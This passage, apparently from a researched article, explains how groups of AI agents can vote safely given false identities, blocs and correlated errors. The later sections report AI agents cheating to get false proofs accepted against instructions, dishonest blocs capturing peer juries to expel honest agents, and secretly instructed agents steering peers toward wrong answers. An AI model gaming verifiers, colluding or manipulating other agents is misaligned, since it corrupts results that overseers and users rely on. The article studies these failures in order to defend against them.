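The nine agents' tie-breaking order already favours C, so they might accept unequal treatment of the plans, but they still can't meet the strong condition. Under a rule that meets it, an agent does at least as well by voting honestly as it would by also casting a false ballot under a second identity. By participation, it does at least as well with both ballots counted as with only the false one. Voting honestly is therefore at least as good as lying, so the rule is strategy-proof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must have a dictator if three or more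 plans can win, but a rule that ignores names can't have one.

With two options, a few rules still resist false identities. Suppose the group must either keep the old login code or change it, and either result is possible. If all agents agree, the rule can follow them. If they disagree, the numbers on each side can't matter, so the rule must always favour the same side. This means that either one vote is enough to change the code or any voter can veto the change.

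Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof that the same two rules apply when a group chooses a set of features, provided that whether an agent wants one feature doesn't depend on which others the release includes. A strategy-proof and false-name-proof rule that allows every combination must then include each feature either if at least one agent wants it or only if all do. In the earlier example, three agents each objected to a different login feature so strongly that they preferred none of the features to all three. Requiring one vote per feature gives them all three, while requiring unanimity gives them none, which they all prefer.

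Even these rules fail when the value of one feature depends on the others. For example, if there is time to test only two features, an agent may want any two but not all three, and it may gain by abstaining. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can remove both the incentive to abstain and the incentive to repeat a ballot if the rule allows every combination, treats the features alike and asks each voter only for its favourite combination.

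Slightly more is possible when preferences are single-peaked. A 2011 result by Todo and colleagues allows a rule that keeps a default plan unless all agents want to move away from it in the same direction. The group then moves only as far as the agent that wants the smallest change would like. Each agent still has a veto, but the group can at least take a step that everyone supports.

Letting the rule use random draws doesn't help much. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies every randomized rule that is strongly false-name-proof, satisfies participation and treats all options alike. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks any option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. The nine agents disagree about every pair of plans, so each plan would win a third of the time, as if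 nobody had voted. Even if all nine ranked B first, C second and A third, B would win at most two-thirds of the time.

Charging for votes doesn't solve the problem if the charge is calculated separately for each name. Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes under one name. An owner that splits those credits equally among four names can buy 5 votes under each, or 20 in total, and with 100 names it can buy 100. If the organiser gives every registered agent its own 100 credits, four names can buy 40 votes. The Clarke tax has a similar weakness because two identities with one owner can shield each other from the tax, as two colluding agents can.

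### Verified identity

The nine companies can avoid most of these problems by giving votes to companies instead of agents. Each company names one agent to cast its vote. That agent signs the ballot cryptographically, and the other companies check the signature against a key they have on file. A company can then run as many copies as it likes without gaining a vote. This works because the companies already know one another and can agree on a list of voters.

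An open network, in which thousands of owners may connect agents, needs an organisation to check identities. That organisation learns who is voting and can refuse to register an owner it dislikes, so voters have to trust it much as they would trust a central controller. Owners can still get around these checks by setting up subsidiaries or paying other people to register. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna say that none of the usual defences, including unique identifiers, is foolproof.

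### A price for each identity

A group that can't verify identities may still be able to make them expensive. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, study votes between two options. Each voter's first vote is free, and each extra vote costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. Under their best rule, an option with all the votes wins. Otherwise the leading option wins with this probability, up to a maximum of 1:

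½ + c × (lead in votes)

An extra vote costs c and raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so no voter gains by buying one. If c is 0.15, B's lead of 6 to 3 over C gives it a 95% chance, and its lead of 5 to 4 over A gives it 65%. The outcome is random only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Such close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1.

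However, an extra account has to cost more when winning is worth more. Suppose C is worth $100,000 to one company and another account costs $10. Then c is 0.0001, and B's lead of 6 to 3 gives it only a 50.03% chance of winning. The group can use plain majority voting safely only if an extra vote costs at least half of what winning is worth. Wagman and Conitzer give a puzzle at registration as an example of a cost. Such a puzzle was a nuisance for people in 2008 but is a weak barrier to a capable agent.

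Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. If c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2, the two supporters of one option can each buy one more vote. Their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.3. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such deals, but it gives B only a 62% chance when B leads 6 to 3. The rule doesn't reliably improve in larger electorates either. If c is 0.1 and neither option has more than two thirds of the support, it picks the less popular one at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

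A low price also fails to protect random dictatorship, under which the group draws one ballot and adopts its first choice. Suppose an agent gains 10 if one of its ballots is drawn and nothing otherwise, the other voters have three identities between them, and each identity costs 0.1. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna use these figures for a shared reward. One identity is worth 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 to the agent, and two are worth 3.8. The agent would do best with 14, which are worth about 6.8. The price would have to be at least 1.5 to make a second identity unprofitable here.

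For shared rewards, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider shrinking the total as more identities appear. If identities are free and shares are equal, two identities together must receive no more than one would alone, so each added identity must cut everyone's share at least in half. Nine honest agents would then divide at most 9/256 of the original reward, or about 3.5%. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also show that mechanisms that normally resist false names can fail if an owner can commit to how each of its identities will behave. An owner of software agents may be able to do this by publishing and locking their code.

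### Votes weighted by stake or reputation

Some systems, including many blockchains, weight each vote by the money or tokens the voter has deposited. If weight is strictly proportional to the deposit, an owner who deposits 100 has the same total weight under one name or four. If weight grows more slowly than the deposit, as it does under quadratic voting, owners gain weight by splitting their money among several names. They gain by pooling it under one name if weight grows faster. So a group can't reduce the influence of its richest members by changing the formula unless it also knows which names belong to them.

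If votes are weighted in proportion to deposits, one of the nine companies can decide every majority vote alone by depositing more than half of the money. A deposit, like a payment under the Clarke tax, reflects wealth as well as need. Deposits can discourage fraud if the group may confiscate them, but then somebody has to judge who has committed fraud.

Weighting votes by reputation gives new identities little influence until they build a record. It suits groups that can check past work, for example by seeing whether an agent's patches passed their tests. But an owner can run twenty agents that do honest minor work for months and then use their combined reputation in one important vote. If the group responds by making reputation slower to earn, honest newcomers have to wait longer for influence too. A record of good patches may also be weak evidence of whether an agent will vote against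 its owner's interests.

### A protected status quo

The group can instead accept that some voters are false and limit what they can change. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option, because an organiser who leaves it out has in effect vetoed it. Listing it doesn't always prevent a change that most voters oppose. In an example from Richelson, where s is the status quo, three voters rank the options a, s, b, c; four rank them c, s, a, b; and two rank them b, s, c, a. Under plurality, c wins with four votes, although five of the nine voters prefer s to c.

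Gal Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon turned this idea into a defence against false identities. They require safety, which means that false voters can't change the status quo against the will of the honest voters, and liveness, which means that the honest voters can still change it despite the false ones. For a vote on one proposal, both are possible as long as fewer than a third of all voters are false.

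Let s be the share of votes that come from false identities, and suppose a change needs more than ½ + s/2 of all votes. This rule is safe because, even if every false identity supports a change, more than (1 − s)/2 of all votes must come from honest supporters, which is a majority of the honest voters. Honest voters have a share of 1 − s, so they can pass a change that every false identity opposes only if 1 − s > ½ + s/2, which gives the limit s < 1/3.

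In a group with nine honest agents, a change needs five votes plus one for each false identity. With four false identities, it needs 9 votes out of 13, so the honest agents can still pass it if they are unanimous. With five, it needs 10 out of 14, so the false voters can block any change. The group can therefore still make decisions almost up to the one-third limit, but more of its honest members must agree as false identities are added.

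Honest agents that don't vote make the problem worse. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) give an example with two false voters and three honest supporters of the status quo. If two of the honest voters abstain, the false voters win by 2 to 1. The remedy is to add virtual votes for the status quo, and two are enough here to keep it by 3 to 2. In general, if s is the share of registered voters who are false and m is the share who are honest but abstain, the group can have both safety and liveness only when 3s + 2m is less than 1. With 10% false voters, fewer than 35% can abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism does better if any of the honest voters may be the ones who abstain. The trade-off improves if abstentions are random, or if absent voters delegate their votes to the active voter with the closest views.

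This defence requires an upper limit on the number of false identities, though not a list of them. If the group guesses too low, false voters can push a change through. The defence also assumes that the status quo is safe. The nine companies' current login code has a fault, and an attacker who wants to exploit it would benefit if every plan failed. Each false identity would raise the number of votes needed to repair the fault.

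### The one-third limit in Byzantine agreement

In the distributed computing problem called Byzantine agreement, machines exchange messages to agree on a value, but some may be faulty and send different messages to different machines. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signed messages, the working machines can be guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of all the machines are faulty.

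Suppose three of ten machines are faulty, and a machine accepts a value once seven machines have backed it. The seven honest machines can reach that number without help. Any two sets of seven out of ten share at least four machines, and at least one of those must be honest. An honest machine won't back two values at once, so two different values can't both get seven backers.

Byzantine agreement ensures that all honest machines record the same value, but not that most of them started with it. The usual definition restricts the result only when every honest machine starts with the same value. If six honest machines start with B and three with C, a protocol that settles on C has still reached Byzantine agreement. The voting limit concerns whether false voters can override the honest majority, so it would apply even if one perfectly reliable machine counted all the ballots.

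If messages arrive within a known time, signatures let machines agree on what a sender said even when more than a third of them are faulty, because a machine can't forge another's message. Signatures don't raise the voting limit, since a false identity can sign its ballot like any other voter. A group without a trusted counter may therefore need Byzantine agreement to make sure that all owners hold the same ballots, and a separate protection to limit the effect of false ones. Byzantine agreement also assumes a fixed list of machines, so an attacker that can add identities freely can exceed its limit on faulty machines too.

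### Real agents that vote as a bloc

Identity checks don't stop agents with different owners from agreeing to vote together. Suppose nine agents decide between two options, and each is equally likely to prefer either. If all nine vote independently, each gets the result it prefers 64% of the time. If three of them hold a private majority vote first and then all support its winner, each of the three gets the result it prefers 70% of the time. The figure for the other six falls to 58%, which gives them a reason to form a bloc of their own. A bloc of five wins every vote, so any three of its members who agree can decide the result for all nine agents.

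Whether a bloc lasts depends on whether its members can get a better deal elsewhere. On the original ballots for the three plans, any five agents can force a plan through. B's two supporters could join C's three and elect C in order to stop A. But A's four supporters also prefer B to C, so they can offer to vote for B, and B's supporters should accept. That deal is stable because B is the Condorcet winner, so no five agents all prefer the same other plan. On the ballots that form a majority cycle, at least five agents prefer the same alternative to whichever plan a bloc agrees on, so a better offer can break any deal. Agents can hold such a bloc together only by binding themselves, for example by running voting code that they can't change before the count.

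Agents that share a model and similar instructions may vote as a bloc without making a deal or even exchanging a message. Copies may also make the same mistakes, which the next section covers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites research in which populations of language-model agents formed shared conventions on their own and developed collective biases that no single agent showed. A rule against secret agreements would not catch such a bloc.

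### Captured juries

Large groups can save computation by leaving some decisions to a small jury drawn at random. The danger is that a bloc may get most of the seats. If the bloc's share of a large population is p, its chance of holding at least three of five seats is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Bloc's share of all agents | Majority of 5 jurors | Majority of 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.1% |
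| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |

Increasing the jury's size makes a bloc less likely to control it if the bloc is a minority of the agents, but more likely if it is a majority. A minority bloc can also improve its chances by trying with several juries. With 30% of the agents, it has about an even chance of controlling at least one of four five-member juries.

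Google DeepMind has studied how groups of agents deal with fraud by their own members. In an experiment from September 2026, 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that one agent found a way to get false solutions accepted, and that the method spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter objected. According to tbreak, the objectors audited the false solutions, messaged other agents, boycotted the task and filed complaints, all without human prompting.

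In December 2026, DeepMind published *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a study of what happens when agents can punish fraud. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Most of the agents ran on two Gemini 4 models. Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones accumulated in the agents' shared library. With the tools, in runs without a coordinated takeover, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

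This is strong evidence that juries can deal with isolated fraud, at least where jurors can check the facts. Jurors could do so here because the conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language in which software can verify a proof. Isolated cheats also have little chance of controlling a jury. Even if the 14% who cheated in the September experiment had voted as a bloc, they would have held a majority on only about 2% of random five-member juries. The nine companies' disputes would be harder to judge, because no program can verify whether an agent ranked the plans as its owner wished.

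The peer juries failed when a coordinated, dishonest bloc made up about half of the agents, because the bloc could take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. Random selection alone would give a bloc of that size control of half of all juries with an odd number of members, whatever their size. Wrongful expulsions then make the next capture easier. If a bloc of 50 in a group of 100 gets ten honest agents expelled and loses none of its own, its share rises to 56%, and its chance of controlling a five-member jury rises to 60%.

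Requiring more votes to expel an agent reduces wrongful expulsions but also protects guilty agents. If expulsion takes four votes out of five, a bloc of 30% can expel an honest agent by its own votes on only 3% of juries, but it can prevent the expulsion of one of its members on 47%. With a bloc of half, the figures are 19% and 81%. Safety and liveness conflict here too, and no threshold resolves the conflict when the bloc is that large.

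EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary peer juries did. Both kinds of jury make the group depend on whoever selects the jurors. A dishonest selector could fill every jury with its allies, even if honest agents far outnumbered them.

Organisers can also limit the number of jurors from each owner. If one company runs 30 of 100 agents, a limit of one juror per owner gives it at most one of five seats, whereas without the limit it would have a 16% chance of a majority. Organisers need to verify who owns each agent for this to work. The limit does not stop several owners from secretly agreeing to vote together, and such a group would still gain seats in proportion to the number of owners it recruits.

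## Votes on what is true, and why agreeing agents can be wrong

The blocs in the previous section formed on purpose. Honest agents can also choose the same wrong answer because they make the same mistakes or copy one another. If the nine companies again all want the login plan with the fewest security holes, they can judge a voting procedure by how often it selects that plan.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

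Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the source of the two conditions given earlier for trusting a majority, that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters' errors are independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that in the original version, voters choose between two options and each is right with the same probability p. Under the two conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

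For an odd number n of agents, that chance is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

Here k is the number of agents that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Each agent in the table is right 60% of the time. In the last column, the agents answer half of the questions independently. On each of the other questions, they all give the same answer, which is also right 60% of the time.

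| Number of agents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |

When agents share answers, adding more of them cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 agents is right 2% of the time.

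The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right when it leads by d votes and errors are independent:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>d</sup>)

If p is 60%, a vote of 6 to 5 or 51 to 50 is no more reliable than a single agent, while a unanimous vote of 11 independent agents is right 99% of the time. But if the agents share an answer half the time, as in the table's last column, a unanimous vote of 11 is right only 60% of the time, because nearly all unanimous votes come from shared answers. A vote of 8 to 3 is more reliable, at 88%, because the agents split only when they answer independently. An operator who doesn't know how often the agents share answers can't tell how much to trust a unanimous vote.

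The nine agents now have three plans to choose from instead of two. Choi, Zhu and Li prove in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that plurality voting still finds the right answer in a large enough group if the agents answer independently and each is more likely to give the right answer than any other. Picking the safest plan 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% can be enough. But if the agents are copies of one model that picks a particular unsafe plan 50% of the time, adding copies makes the group more likely to choose that plan, because the vote finds the model's most frequent answer even when it is wrong.

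### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, which had 349 models and usually more options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

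Random choice is a low standard for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two careful reasoners could choose the same one. In a vote, though, the models' votes go to the same wrong option whether they learned the same misconception or each reached it alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

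k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation in which the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. The established methods Kohli tried for giving more accurate judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the correct answers. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose.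 The judges would probably share fewer errors on questions with clear answers, but they do still share some.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right. Identifying the best model requires an answer key, however. Without one, a group may pick a mediocre model, and voting offers some protection against that.

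Voting cannot select the right answer if no agent gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, every model was wrong, so no vote among them could be right on more than 94.8%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. The 5.2% amounts to 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

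Pairwise correlations between agents' errors don't show how often all the agents in a group are wrong together. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might be wrong on the same quarter of the questions, with a different agent alone wrong on each remaining quarter. They would then all be wrong together 25% of the time. Alternatively, a different pair might be wrong on each of three quarters, with no agent wrong on the last. All three would then never be wrong on the same question. Developers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, on questions with known answers.

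### Different models, different inputs

A natural remedy is to use models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps less than one might expect. If two agents accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

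If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each agent's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Adding a more accurate agent can therefore help more than adding one whose errors are less correlated with the others'.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

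They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. An operator can ask each agent separately whether plan A has more security holes than plan B, and whether it has fewer. If the two plans don't tie, exactly one of these claims is true. Two agents that both accept both claims must share an error. The check misses agents that accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are more dangerous because their answers look sound.

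Giving agents different information may do more than giving them different models. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers ran on the same model but received different examples or different parts of a meeting. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. The nine companies could similarly have some agents read the code, some run attacks on it and some study past incidents, instead of giving all nine the same summary.

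### Comparisons of voting, debate and consensus

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems and tested ten decision methods. Ten agents running the same model each ranked the options in multiple-choice questions, and the baseline was one randomly chosen agent's ballot. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, plurality voting raised accuracy from 75.6% to 82.5% for GPT-4 and from 60.8% to 65.9% for GPT-3.5, but only from 72.8% to 72.9% for the 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. Three agents produced most of the gain, and most methods remained accurate until about four of the ten ballots were random.

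The voting rule hardly mattered in this experiment. GPT-4 scored 81.9% under each of five other rules that use rankings, including Borda's rule and instant runoff. This is unsurprising when the voters are copies of one model, because their ballots seldom form patterns that lead the rules to different winners. Part of GPT-4's gain may come from a weak baseline, since a single GPT-4 agent was much more accurate when it had to score the options as well as rank them.

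Choi and colleagues tested whether agents answer more accurately if they debate before voting. Five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, and their votes were counted either immediately or after two to five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, an immediate vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the immediate vote's lead over debate with Qwen comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two averaged nearly the same.

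Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. An agent chooses an answer with probability proportional to its tally, and adds one to that tally each time it reads the answer from another agent. If every agent starts with a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, so its chance of being right stays at 60% on average. In this model, debate can make the agents agree but can't be expected to make them more accurate. The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can recognise a valid correction, like the one in Ruan and colleagues' example that found its own arithmetic error.

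*Voting or Consensus?* compared two ways for agents to settle on an answer after a discussion. Three agents running Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, either voted on the proposed answers or kept talking until enough of them agreed. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three voting rules for voting and three levels of required agreement for consensus. It excludes approval voting because the agents approved so many answers that 59% of those votes ended without a decision.

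| Task | One agent reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Voting's advantage on reasoning comes almost entirely from the reading test and the murder mysteries. Voting groups also discussed for longer. They could vote only after three rounds and took 3.38 on average, while consensus groups took 1.42. The thesis behind this work, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (finished in 2024, posted in 2026), added a third procedure in which one agent acts as judge. Like voting, this procedure did better on logic than on knowledge.

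*L-MAD* compared voting and consensus on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a legal statement follows from Japanese statutes. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Best method without discussion | Consensus | Voting after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

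Four models are too few to establish that consensus suits large models and voting suits small ones. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and voting's lead with Qwen3 8B is about six questions. Discussion made the weakest model worse under both procedures. It also didn't help the strongest model, which did best by taking the majority of three separate answers without discussion.

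"Voting" means two different things in these studies. Choi and colleagues counted answers that the agents had reached alone, while the other two counted answers after discussion, when the agents were no longer independent. A developer who has to choose without testing should probably start by having the agents answer separately and counting their answers, which takes little compute and did well in both studies that tried it. *Voting or Consensus?* also found that having every agent write its own draft before the discussion improved results by up to 3.3%. But all these results come from small or old models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument.

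### Conformity

In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, agents chose between two arbitrary labels with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. Each agent started with a random label. At each step, one agent saw the labels of all the others and chose again. Let m be the first label's lead as a share of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.2. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first label closely followed

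½(tanh(βm) + 1)

β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. When β is 0, an agent ignores the others and picks at random. When it is 1, an agent that sees a split of 60 to 40 picks the leading label about 60% of the time, so the lead stays roughly the same. When it is 3.75, a value they used to describe GPT-4 Turbo, an agent that sees the same split picks the leading label 82% of the time, and a label with a small accidental lead soon takes over the group.

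The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest size they examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed for agreement. The estimates at the largest sizes are rough, since GPT-4 Turbo had only one run with 1,000 agents. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) covered the work when *Science Advances* published it that August.

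Following the majority did no harm in this experiment because neither label was wrong, but it can do harm when agents can choose wrongly. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports two follow-up papers that found conformity to incorrect answers and unsafe values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which studied nine models, found that agents with acceptable individual leanings could settle on an unacceptable position as a group. A few hostile agents could push a group past a tipping point, and the group didn't return to its earlier position after the manipulation stopped.

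Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied one agent that makes the final decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The tasks covered social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5. Most deciding agents withstood one or two dishonest peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model was similarly vulnerable as the decider.

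Some of this deference is sensible. An agent that believes its peers are honest and independent should give weight to three matching answers. A majority vote of the five peers would also have failed when three agreed on a wrong answer, so the deciding agent added little protection beyond a vote count. It is harder to justify the agent's response to a single dishonest peer, which did more damage when it argued at greater length and could also sway the decision by appealing to its own expertise or to logic.

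Conformity probably explains part of the earlier finding that debating groups rarely overturn their initial majority, even when it is wrong. The initial majority is often right, so keeping it can be good judgement, but agents that weighed arguments well would overturn wrong majorities much more often than right ones.

An agent may also conform in public while disagreeing in private. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed the view that seemed to have support. After the discussion, agents underestimated that opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the statement that others appeared supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 points on average. DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi models still conformed more than 83% of the time after the experimenters also removed the instruction to fit in.

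Conformity is especially harmful when agents vote openly and in sequence. Suppose 101 agents vote aloud in turn, each would be right 60% of the time alone, and everyone copies the leading answer once it is two votes ahead. The right answer reaches that lead first with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), so the group is right only 69% of the time, even though the final count may look overwhelming. If the agents had voted without seeing one another's ballots, the group would have been right 98% of the time.

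### Sealed ballots by commit and reveal

A trusted operator can collect the ballots privately and publish them together. If the nine companies trust no operator, their agents can seal the ballots themselves, using a hash function. This turns any text into a short code that anyone can recompute from the text but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The vote takes five steps:

1. Each agent writes its ballot and adds a long random number.
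2. It publishes the hash of the two together, which commits it to that ballot.
3. When the deadline passes, the group accepts no more commitments.
4. Each agent then reveals its ballot and random number.
5. Everyone recomputes the hashes, rejects any ballot that doesn't match its commitment, and counts the rest.

The random number is necessary because three plans allow only six rankings. Without it, another agent could hash all six and see which code matched. The agents also need a rule for any agent that never reveals its ballot. An agent that waits until the others have revealed theirs can see whether its own ballot would help or hurt, and may claim to have crashed to avoid revealing it. The group could fine that agent, or count the missing ballot as a vote for a default plan.

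Sealed ballots stop agents from copying each other's votes, but not from copying opinions they heard in the discussion. To keep the first judgements independent, the group should collect sealed votes before anybody speaks. It could then hold a second sealed vote after the discussion and compare the results.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulates a protocol in which agents cast sealed votes on which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. Each simulation had 100 agents and 1,000 entries, with five reviewers per entry. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents were honest and the rest included lazy, malicious, faulty and sycophantic ones. With the full protocol, 82.6% of accepted entries were good, compared with 74.4% without sealed votes. In a harsher scenario with 25% honest agents, removing sealed votes lowered the share from 80.7% to 72.1%. Removing sealed votes made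 more difference than removing any other part of the protocol that Johnson tested this way, including the extra weight for agents with good reputations.

The agents in this simulation followed simple fixed rules and did not run on language models. Johnson programmed the sycophants to agree with the reviewer with the highest reputation, so sealed votes were bound to help, and how much they helped depends on that assumption. The protocol also raises an agent's reputation when its vote matches the final decision. A language-model agent could respond by voting for whatever it expects the majority to choose, and sealing the votes can't prevent that.

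Sealed voting can also reduce accountability. Under commit and reveal, everyone eventually learns how each agent voted, so an agent trying to avoid retaliation may still vote for the option it expects to win. Keeping ballots anonymous after the count would remove that incentive, but then nobody could identify the agents that approved a harmful update or notice that several always vote together. Johnson suggests leaving names off the ballots but letting each agent verify that its own was counted correctly, which would still not show who cast which vote.

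For factual questions, the nine companies have a further reason to publish named ballots after the count. Once they learn which plan was safest, they can work out how often each agent is right and which agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. With anonymous ballots, they could measure only the group's record and couldn't tell whether the nine votes reflected nine independent opinions or far fewer.
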